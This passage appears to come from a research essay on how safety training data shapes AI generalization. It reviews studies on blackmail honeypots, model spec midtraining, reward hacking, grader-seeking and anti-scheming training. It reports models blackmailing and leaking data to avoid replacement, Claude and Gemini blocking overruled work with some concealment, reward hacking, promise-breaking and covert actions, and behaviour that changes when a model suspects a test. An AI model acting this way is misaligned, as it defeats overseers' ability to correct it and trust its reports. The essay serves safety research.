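Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work. They ran most experiments on Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. The results may also depend on Anthropic's own training systems and base models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. Capability training could therefore still cause other failures, even if it didn't cause the blackmail.

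They also warn that their honeypots cover only a few situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in later models. In one scenario, an AI agent works on an AI company's project to remove a model's internal representations associated with introspection. The agent has objected on AI welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it.

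Five Claude models, run 20 times each, blocked or altered the work without permission in 39 of 100 runs and told the team every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11. The agent was called Gemini in the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, so a model can act against its operators even without an unfamiliar name.

Claude's open interventions are harder to explain as a return to stories about evil AIs. It looks more like Claude put concern for AI welfare ahead of deference to the project lead. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one partly against Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Replacing the welfare objection with one about cost or data quality would test whether the models act on concern for welfare in particular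 or resist being overruled on any subject.

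## Safety gained per training token: data close to the test and far from it

Anthropic concluded that gaps in Claude 4's safety training largely caused the blackmail, and then had to decide what data to fill them with. Kutasov and colleagues compared datasets that closely resembled the honeypot evaluations with one that looked quite different. The different one, a small set of chats in which the model only gives advice, reduced misconduct as much as a dataset 28 times its size made up of near-copies of the test.

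### What a useful data-response curve needs

To learn whether a difference in training data caused a difference in safety, researchers have to keep the test and the starting model fixed while they change the data. They also need to try several amounts of each kind of data, because two amounts can't show whether safety improves gradually or suddenly.

Experiments have to vary the amount of training data separately from its variety. Suppose a developer trains one office assistant on 1,000 email tasks and another on 10,000 tasks from email, databases and shared drives. If the second assistant is safer, the cause could be the extra data or the extra variety. Holding the total at 10,000 tasks while changing the number of environments removes this ambiguity.

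A second test that differs from the training data shows whether the improvement extends beyond the first test. Researchers also need to measure lost usefulness, since an assistant that refuses every task is perfectly safe. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,749 examples of agentic requests, with refusals for the harmful ones and tool calls for the harmless ones. The model's safety rate on the AgentHarm benchmark rose from 60.8 to 100 percent, but the model also became less useful, which a curve of safety alone would not show.

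### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, such as one in which an AI could sabotage a competing AI. They kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them (30 million tokens). The average misalignment rate across the three honeypots fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

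The safety gain was smaller than expected under either explanation, a coverage gap or a wrong value. The training data was very close to the test, so it should have filled a coverage gap. It should also have corrected a proxy such as "pursue the goal in the system prompt", because the scenarios put that proxy in conflict with the intended action, and every transcript showed the intended action.

One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 percent of test runs before this training, so transcripts of similar good runs gave it little new to imitate. The transcripts also left the reasons for good conduct unclear. In one quoted transcript, an AI that assesses damaged ships declines to sabotage a rival system, but much of its analysis is about how the rival threatens its goals. An AI that cared only about those goals might also have declined if it thought sabotage was too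 risky.

The researchers then improved the reasoning in the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt during generation, for example to work openly within established rules and let humans make the final decision. They removed the instruction before training. With the best instruction, the misalignment rate fell to about 3 percent, and the results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. A larger dataset of about 85 million tokens brought the rate down to about 1 percent.

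Misalignment fell further when the training data paired well-behaved responses with the opposite kind of instruction, which told the AI to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This fits the value explanation well, because the response now openly conflicts with the instruction, and a model that simply pursued the goals in its prompt couldn't have produced that response.

Training on transcripts selected by the preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked even worse than training on transcripts selected for good actions. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated about proper conduct in these scenarios. This complicates the case against flawed rewards as an explanation for unsafe behavior. Claude 4's safety training contained few such scenarios for the preference model to score wrongly, but developers who add them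 need a model that scores them correctly.

### Advice to people facing a dilemma

The dataset that looked least like the test contained 3 million tokens of chat. In each conversation, a user asks for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, which the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be free to affect more than 10 percent of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because the decision belongs to the grid's teams, its leadership and possibly regulators. It then suggests ways to speed up human approval. Claude has no tools in this conversation and does not face a dilemma itself.

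| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypot scenarios, better-reasoned responses, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

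To make the advice data, the researchers had Claude draft and revise a user's request, then answer it under an instruction to follow the constitution. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Skipping the revision of the request gave a misalignment rate of 2 percent, which is within the margin of error, but skipping the rewrite of the answer gave 19 percent, hardly better than no extra training. Chats about dilemmas therefore did little by themselves, and most of the gain depended on the content of the answers.

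Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches a model more than showing the action. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer can change its advice as well as its reasons. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the recommendation in each answer fixed and rewriting only the explanation.

### Better on the test, no better elsewhere

The second test was an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct than the honeypots. Training on near-copies of the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this test. The model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

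A developer could see the same thing with the office assistant. After training on thousands of invented suppliers who ask for the client list, it might stop leaking the list by email but still expose customers' names in a database. If the assistant had a coverage gap, the training closed it only around email. If it had a wrong value, the training may have replaced that value with a narrow rule about suppliers and lists. The test score would improve in both cases, but the developer could no longer use the test to detect the wider problem.

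Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiment's result but can't isolate the effect of the honeypot training.

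### The 28-fold figure

The figure of 28 comes from dividing 85 million tokens of well-reasoned honeypot data by 3 million tokens of advice data, the amounts that gave about the same misalignment rate. The comparison included only two amounts of honeypot data and one of advice data, so it does not show whether 1 million tokens of advice would have done as well or 30 million would have done better.

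The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the misalignment rates, because both rates are close to zero. Between the two amounts of honeypot data, the misalignment rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. On that trend, if the true rate after the advice training were 2 percent instead of 1, about 43 million tokens of honeypot data would match it, and the ratio would drop to about 14.

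A more serious problem is that the datasets differ in quality as well as in distance from the test. Only the advice answers went through the final rewrite. Without it, the advice data left misalignment at 19 percent, while honeypot responses written under a good instruction brought it to about 3 percent. So when the responses were of roughly similar quality, the data close to the test did much better, though it had about ten times as many tokens. Researchers could settle the matter by rewriting the honeypot responses the same way and training on 3 million tokens of them.

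The advice data is also closer to the test than it looks. To generate it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour they were worried about, which was an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. So although the conversations differ from the honeypots in form, they were meant to address the same failing.

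### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution mixed with stories about admirable AIs. With a large, well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They tried sets of several sizes, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

This is the closest their work comes to a full dose curve, but the smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so the mixture changed as well as the amount. The documents also can't be compared with the advice data token for token, because the two results come from different tests and models. The 65 percent is for blackmail alone, in a model that had received only a little generic fine-tuning after the documents stage, while the 22 percent is an average over three scenarios for a finished commercial model.

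Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. But training on more documents would probably improve both, so the correlation is weak evidence that remembering the text caused the better behaviour.

### Gains from data that looks unlike the test

If a trained habit simply weakened as the test became less like the training data, as in the made-up model of the office assistant, training on chats without tools should have made an agent reading a company's email only slightly safer.

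OpenAI has found similar transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A comparison model trained on standard data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40 percent. Both models got the same amount of computation, so extra training can't explain the difference. But the experiment tested only one amount of health data, so it shows how far the gains spread but not how they grow with more data.

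A defender of the coverage explanation can reply that the advice data and the honeypots are close in the way that matters, because both involve a tempting goal that someone could reach by breaking a norm. This may well be right, but it counts as a prediction only if researchers decide how close the two are before running the experiment.

The gains also don't show whether the model already had the right value and learned from the advice to apply it when it acts, or had a wrong value that the advice replaced. Advice can help separate the right value from a proxy such as "help whoever sets the goal, by whatever means", even though the assistant takes no action, because advising a user against a norm-breaking shortcut conflicts with that proxy.

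The origin of the data gives some support to the first possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training advice that largely eliminated its own misconduct, so it could already produce the right answers when shown the constitution. But a model can know what the constitution recommends without being disposed to follow it. Researchers could test this by putting the same passages in the untrained model's prompt and running the honeypots. If misconduct fell as far as it does after training, the model would mainly have needed a reminder of what it already knew.

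Resistance to further training can also help distinguish a replaced value from a suppressed one, because a replaced value should be harder to bring back. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. A model previously trained on beneficial traits in many domains kept better scores on alignment evaluations than the comparison model. They say further work is needed to find the source of this resistance.

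### Four doses of dilemmas

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, come closer to a curve for chat data. They had an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training dilemmas and judge its own answers against principles adapted partly from Claude's constitution. The dilemmas come in pairs of prompts that differ in one key fact, such as whether the AI has authorization. That fact changes the right response, so a model can't get both prompts right by reacting to the general look of the situation.

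They began with 935 short scenarios and generated one, two, four or eight pairs from each, excluding pairs that failed their checks. All the training data was single-turn chat. The table shows the results on public tests, including a version of the blackmail scenario.

| Attempts to write a pair per scenario | Unethical actions in the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios | Harmful tasks carried out (AgentHarm score) | Harmless tasks completed (AgentHarm score) |
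|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 16.0 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 16.3 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 15.9 | 79.1 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 14.8 | 76.7 |

The experiment used a fixed set of tests to compare several amounts of training data, and it also measured usefulness, which stayed about the same. Nearly all the improvement came with the smallest amount, roughly 1,800 prompts, so the results don't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. The larger amounts added data but kept the same underlying scenarios, so the results give little evidence about the effect of variety.

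Unethical actions in the three scenarios fell by 95 percent, but the score for carrying out harmful requests fell by only about a third. Someone who looked only at the blackmail suite would overestimate how much safer the model had become.

Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. When Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning off, the model trained on the largest set took unethical actions in 38.4 percent of runs, compared with 84 percent for the original model. This fits the idea that training taught the model to reason from principles it had already learned. The increase in unethical actions is harder to explain if training had fully replaced a wrong value, though the model might recognize fewer conflicts when it doesn't reason first.

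### Counting environments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a full curve of agentic safety against the number of training environments. The ToolHazard experiments by Mou and colleagues did not vary that number, but they did measure usefulness. The larger model completed 75.9 percent of its users' tasks after training, up from 67.6 percent before.

Such curves do exist for skill. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments grew from zero to nearly 2,000, with smaller gains after the first 500. But more environments don't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), agents that work with both images and text succeeded in 36.4 percent of unfamiliar tests after training in 60 environments, but in 23.6 percent after training in 160. Each environment supplied the same number of examples,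 so a shortage of examples per environment doesn't explain the drop.

In the most thorough study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on simulated apps, varying the number of apps while keeping the total number of tasks fixed. With 64 to 512 tasks, agents did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly better. A formula that included the variety of the data predicted the results of larger training runs with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for one that used only the number of tasks.

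If safety behaves similarly, a study with a small budget could wrongly conclude that variety doesn't help. Mou and colleagues estimate that generating and checking one environment cost them about 59 cents, so a thousand would cost around $600, although fewer than half of their valid environments were usable for attacks. Training a separate model for every point on the curve would probably cost far more.

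### Curves that would separate the explanations

Even a full curve over environments would need to track how many of the added tasks are disambiguating. The following figures are invented, like the earlier ones for the office assistant. Suppose a developer trains several copies of an agent on 10,000 safety tasks each. All copies train with the same tools, at a distance of 1 from the test, which is database work that nobody reads. The copies differ only in the share of training tasks whose results nobody reads, and training penalizes leaks in all of them. We assume that the proxy begins to weaken when that share reaches about 1 percent.

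| Share of tasks that nobody reads | Unsafe rate with a coverage gap | Unsafe rate with a steep safe rule | Unsafe rate with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 60% | 55% |
| 1% | 38% | 60% | 45% |
| 10% | 38% | 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 60% | 5% |

Only the proxy column changes. In a second experiment, the developer would keep the share at zero and the total at 10,000 but spread the tasks over more tools until the distance fell from 1 to 0.1. The unsafe rate would fall if the cause were a coverage gap or a steep rule, as in the earlier tables, but not if it were the proxy.

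Unread tasks also look a little more like the unread test, so the first experiment needs a control with an unfamiliar screen layout, like the one suggested for unread email. Response quality also has to stay constant, since Anthropic's results show that it can matter more than anything else in the data.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of the first kind, though without tools. A model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. The researchers trained some models on documents that favoured the charter and others on documents that favoured profit. They then fine-tuned all of them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflicted, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent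 of the time, and models trained on the profit documents maximized profit 92 percent of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The profit model then maximized profit 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent, and the charter model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. The number of examples and the form of the task stayed the same, so a lack of practice with the task can't explain the change. If the charter is the intended value, replacing 2 percent of the data with disambiguating examples halved the use of the proxy, while replacing the same share with bad examples removed most of the intended behaviour.

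The researchers also varied the amount of document data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across three models, but the makeup of the fine-tuning examples still had a larger effect. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare datasets unless researchers also know which motives the examples distinguish.

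## Changing what a model values while its fine-tuning examples stay the same

In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, different documents led two models to learn different motives from the same examples. The design comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In model spec midtraining, researchers train a base model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on conversations that show the desired behaviour. They can change the reason for a behaviour by swapping the documents while keeping the same conversations.

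### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

Li and colleagues started with chat transcripts in which an assistant states its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences would suit someone who likes affordable, widely available things, someone who likes things associated with American culture, or someone with particular tastes in cheese and no wider values.

The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts and tested them on other subjects. To test for affordability, they asked about items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. To test for a liking for American culture, they asked for opinions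 on economic and cultural politics.

On average over four training seeds, each copy followed the value in its own spec. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and then on general instruction data without the cheese transcripts. These copies showed the values less strongly, so the cheese transcripts must have strengthened values the documents had introduced.

Ambiguous examples can strengthen one value more than another, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the affordability documents leave a model with a weight of 0.30 on valuing affordability, 0.05 on valuing American culture, and 0.65 on having no consistent preference. Each cheese example has a probability of 0.9 under either value and 0.5 under no preference. After five examples, Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09. Affordability is still six times as likely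 as American culture, because the examples are equally probable under both values, but both are now more likely than having no preference.

If one added example shows the assistant preferring an expensive American cheese to a cheap foreign one, and that choice has a probability of 0.1 under affordability and 0.9 under American culture, the ratio of affordability to American culture drops from 6:1 to 2:3. Neural networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation fits both the cheese result and the finding by Baines and colleagues that a 2 percent share of conflicting examples can overturn a value.

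The cheese experiment helps distinguish a coverage gap from value misgeneralization because the two copies had identical fine-tuning examples. A question about art was therefore equally far from those examples for both. If only distance from the examples determined generalization, the copies should have answered alike.

A defender of the coverage explanation can reply that the documents are also training data, and that each set may have resembled its own test questions. The documents-only control partly answers this objection, since the documents had less effect without the cheese examples. Questions that set the two values against each other, such as whether to prefer a cheap imported car or an expensive American one, would show more directly which value determines the model's choices.

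This experiment shows that a model's values can affect how it generalizes. Because Li and colleagues instilled those values deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that a wrong value caused any particular failure in a commercial model. An office assistant that leaks a client list may lack training for the situation rather than hold a wrong value.

Researchers could still use the design to investigate the assistant. They would train one copy on documents saying that confidentiality protects clients, and another on documents saying that it keeps the manager from objecting. They would then train both copies on the same email tasks, in which the manager reads everything. If only the second copy leaked when nobody was reading, that would show that the proxy can lead to leaks after training on ordinary data. They could then check whether the original assistant's leaks follow the same pattern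 across many tests.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a honeypot evaluation in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking proprietary data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations without tools, so they looked quite different from the test.

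The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation for this experiment. They explained how fear of termination can distort a model's judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced.

Documents and fine-tuning together cut the misalignment rate from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B, again over four seeds. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, so the documents made a large difference for the first model and a modest one for the second.

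The researchers then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning samples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every sample size. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to match the same model trained without the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less without written reasoning and 10 times less with it. These figures come from a single seed and don't count the documents as training data. With the most fine-tuning data that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test could no longer measure any benefit from them.

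Unlike the cheese experiment, this one had no alternative spec that gave a different reason for the same good behavior. The documents and the test were both about self-preservation, so the documents may have filled a gap in training coverage as well as taught a value.

A comparison of three specs separates these effects somewhat better. All three contained the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many narrower subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and the amounts of documents and fine-tuning data were the same for all three specs. The subrules should help most if models mainly need more cases, and the explanations should help most if models mainly need the right reasons.

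Subrules and explanations each reduced misalignment. Explanations did more than subrules to reduce one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify a harmful action. The rate of this failure in the Qwen2.5 model was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. In the Qwen3 model, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent. But explanations can also imply new cases, so the comparison doesn't fully separate values from coverage.

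### Rules missing from the examples

Baines and colleagues tested how much of a value a model learns from documents when the fine-tuning examples cover only part of it. The documents described all seven clauses of their shipping charter, but the examples demonstrated only five. Every example in this experiment showed a choice that followed the charter.

Models followed the five demonstrated clauses whether or not they had trained on the charter documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Many of the documents included worked examples of AIs applying these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions, the gains shrank.

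In a second setting, they invented a programming language called Python 4 and taught models its rules through documents. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only half of the rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other half less often.

These results give the coverage explanation some support. A model can learn a principle from documents and still apply it weakly in cases that no example demonstrated. Most conditions used a single seed, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

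### Approving of hacking and still generalizing badly

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to control what a model learns from later training. Inoculation prompting is a known way to stop misconduct from spreading after a model learns to hack. It tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could deliver the same message in advance, so that it would also protect the model in training that the developer doesn't control.

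They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model then described hacking much more favourably than before, even when a second model argued against it over several turns. It also became more approving of examples of its own hacking.

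The researchers then trained both models with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat: exiting the program before the tests run, and copying the expected outputs into the answer. For each condition, the researchers did five runs with the original model and four with the document-trained model. As a control, they trained models in a version of the environment without the flaws.

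They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, where higher is worse. Eight came from conversations led by an automated auditor. The other two came from agentic scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for a financial violation or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

The documents made misalignment spread more after the models learned to hack. Models with the documents then scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with nine runs. When the researchers instead put the reassuring message in the training prompt, the original model learned to hack but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

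Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in the monitoring scenario from nearly zero to about 90 percent, and the researchers don't fully understand why. The table omits that scenario.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

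Learning to hack therefore raised the score by 0.134 with the documents and by 0.033 without them. Both groups were hacking nearly all the time by the end, so their final hacking rates can't explain the gap.

### New associations and old ones

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that AIs which hack rewards also tend to be consequentialists, judging actions by their outcomes. Training on these documents alone or learning to hack alone had little effect on the model's ethical reasoning. After both, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from hacking, as they changed what Llama learned from the cheese examples.

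Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily break an old one. They think pretraining links reward hacking to bad character, and that the documents may have strengthened this link by mentioning hacking and alignment together so often. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since the successful documents totaled only 59 million tokens. But they used one model and one training environment, and they acknowledge that much more text or a better-designed set of documents might work.

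The failure may also have come from what the documents said. The sample that Jose and Stastny print praises AIs that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. In the coding environment, the model earned its reward by passing the tests, whether or not it told anyone. A model that had absorbed the documents could still regard silent cheating as wrong. However, the trained model did approve more of its own hacking outputs. Testing documents that praise silent hacking would help settle the question.

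The training method may also have contributed. Jose and Stastny trained a finished assistant on the documents, while Li and colleagues used base models. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that document training can damage a finished assistant in unrelated ways. When they trained the finished Llama-3.3-70B assistant on documents, a measure of how decisively it holds its preferences fell from 84.8 to 41.6. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant, a method they call grafting, the measure fell only to 73.3.

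Document training also made models worse at telling fact from fiction. One assistant based on Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real. Putting a special tag at the start of every document largely prevented this confusion, and Jose and Stastny used such a tag. This damage may therefore have contributed little to their result, but repeating the experiment with grafting would be a good check.

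### Further training as a test of a value

A model can endorse a value and act on it in ordinary tests even if the value doesn't govern what the model learns next. To check whether it does, researchers can give the model further training that could weaken the value, then test the model in situations outside that training. If the value governs the model's behaviour, the model should still act on it in those situations.

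Asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for this test. A few examples that favoured profit changed the choices of Baines and colleagues' charter model, but it still recalled the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples.

The pressure doesn't have to come from opposing examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. The third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

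On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. In agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. In chat tests, both sets of documents tended to help, which suggests they made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model without teaching it a particular value.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. The result leaves open whether the gains would persist under training that discouraged harmlessness.

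| What the documents taught | Later training | Direction of the later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Same as the documents | Gains persisted |
| AIs behave well (6.9-billion-parameter model) | General post-training with safety examples | Mostly the same | Smaller gains persisted |
| AIs behave well (o4-mini-sized model) | Reasoning tasks without safety training | Neutral | No clear gain in agentic tests |
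| A charter for choosing ships | Examples, 2% of which favoured profit | Partly opposed | 13% charter choices instead of 90% |
| Reward hacking is acceptable | Rewards for hacking | Likely to activate an older link between hacking and bad character | More misalignment than without the documents |

The second row shows the experiment by Tice and colleagues, whose documents OpenAI reused. Their gains lasted through post-training that included safety examples, while OpenAI's mostly faded during post-training without them. This fits the idea that the direction of later training matters, but the two experiments also differed in model size and post-training method.

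Besides the direction of later training, Anthropic's models and the Llama model in *Shallow Beliefs* also differed in what they were taught. Anthropic's documents described a character that the company's other training already supported, while Jose and Stastny tried to reverse a common view of cheating. For a fair comparison, researchers could put Anthropic's snapshots through reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks and see whether the misconduct spreads less in those trained on the constitution.

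Enough contrary training might displace any value, so the test should measure how much contrary data this takes and compare it with the amount needed for a model that learned the same behaviour without the documents. Researchers should also check for ordinary forgetting. For example, they could use documents to teach a harmless fact alongside the value. If the model still answered questions about the fact correctly after further training but no longer acted on the value, forgetting would be a poor explanation.

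Further training can also create a new value, and training on documents can help detect it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning had taught OpenAI's o3 to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They took versions of the model from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders want honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences.

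Both copies then faced the same test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and can't finish a coding task without it. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as

gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a behaviour, in this case breaking the promise to finish the task. The first term is how often the model breaks the promise when it believes that the grader (G) favours doing so and the developer (D) opposes it. The second is how often it does so when these preferences are reversed. Early in training the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. Late in training they were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points.

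A lack of training for this situation wouldn't alone explain why the model's honesty came to depend so heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Researchers could test the office assistant the same way, with some documents describing a grader that rewards confidentiality and others describing one that rewards an empty inbox. A large difference in how well the assistant protects the client list would suggest that it does so mainly for the grader's approval. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change what the assistant believes about its grader.

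## Stated reasons and awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well in a held-out environment may be applying what it learned in training, or it may have noticed that it is being tested. To find out which, researchers often read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. They also read this reasoning to learn why a model failed.

### Training against covert action

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

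Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. The principles forbade deception and covert action and required the model to raise conflicts openly with people. The researchers collected good responses from a model that had the principles in its prompt, then trained on those responses with the principles removed. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader given the principles.

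They tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, designed to be very different from the training. OpenAI describes several of them in a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one, the model can falsify a log to hide readings above a threshold. In another, it can claim to have finished an impossible coding task. In a third, it is asked to copy its private survey answers for a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.

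Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had previously trained into it, but they still found misconduct when they searched harder.

Covert behaviour fell thirtyfold across many unfamiliar environments, which looks like strong transfer, but after the training the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning, removing such statements from some runs and inserting them into others. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, reports that covert behaviour rose when the statements were removed and fell when they were inserted. Schoen and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being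 tested explained part of the improvement.

Awareness of being tested would have to be very common to explain the entire drop in o3's covert actions. If o3 was as inclined to act covertly as before the training whenever it didn't suspect a test, awareness must have prevented about 97 percent of the covert actions. Either the model recognized nearly all the tests in which it would have misbehaved, perhaps often without saying so, or the training also improved its behavior when it didn't suspect a test.

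### How recognition can look like a repair

Suppose the developers retrain the office assistant, whose unsafe rate in unread database work was 52 percent with a coverage gap and 55 percent with the proxy. The new training teaches the assistant to recognize staged scenarios but repairs neither problem. The assistant now recognizes the staging in 90 percent of runs, and when it does, it never exposes customers' names. Its measured unsafe rate is then 0.1 × 52, or 5.2 percent, with a coverage gap, and 5.5 percent with the proxy. These rates are close to the 6 and 5 percent that a real repair produced in the earlier examples.

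If an assistant with a coverage gap recognizes a test, it might treat it as another safety exercise and apply the habit it learned from earlier ones. An assistant with the proxy would instead infer that researchers will read the logs, so the test would no longer be a conflict case.

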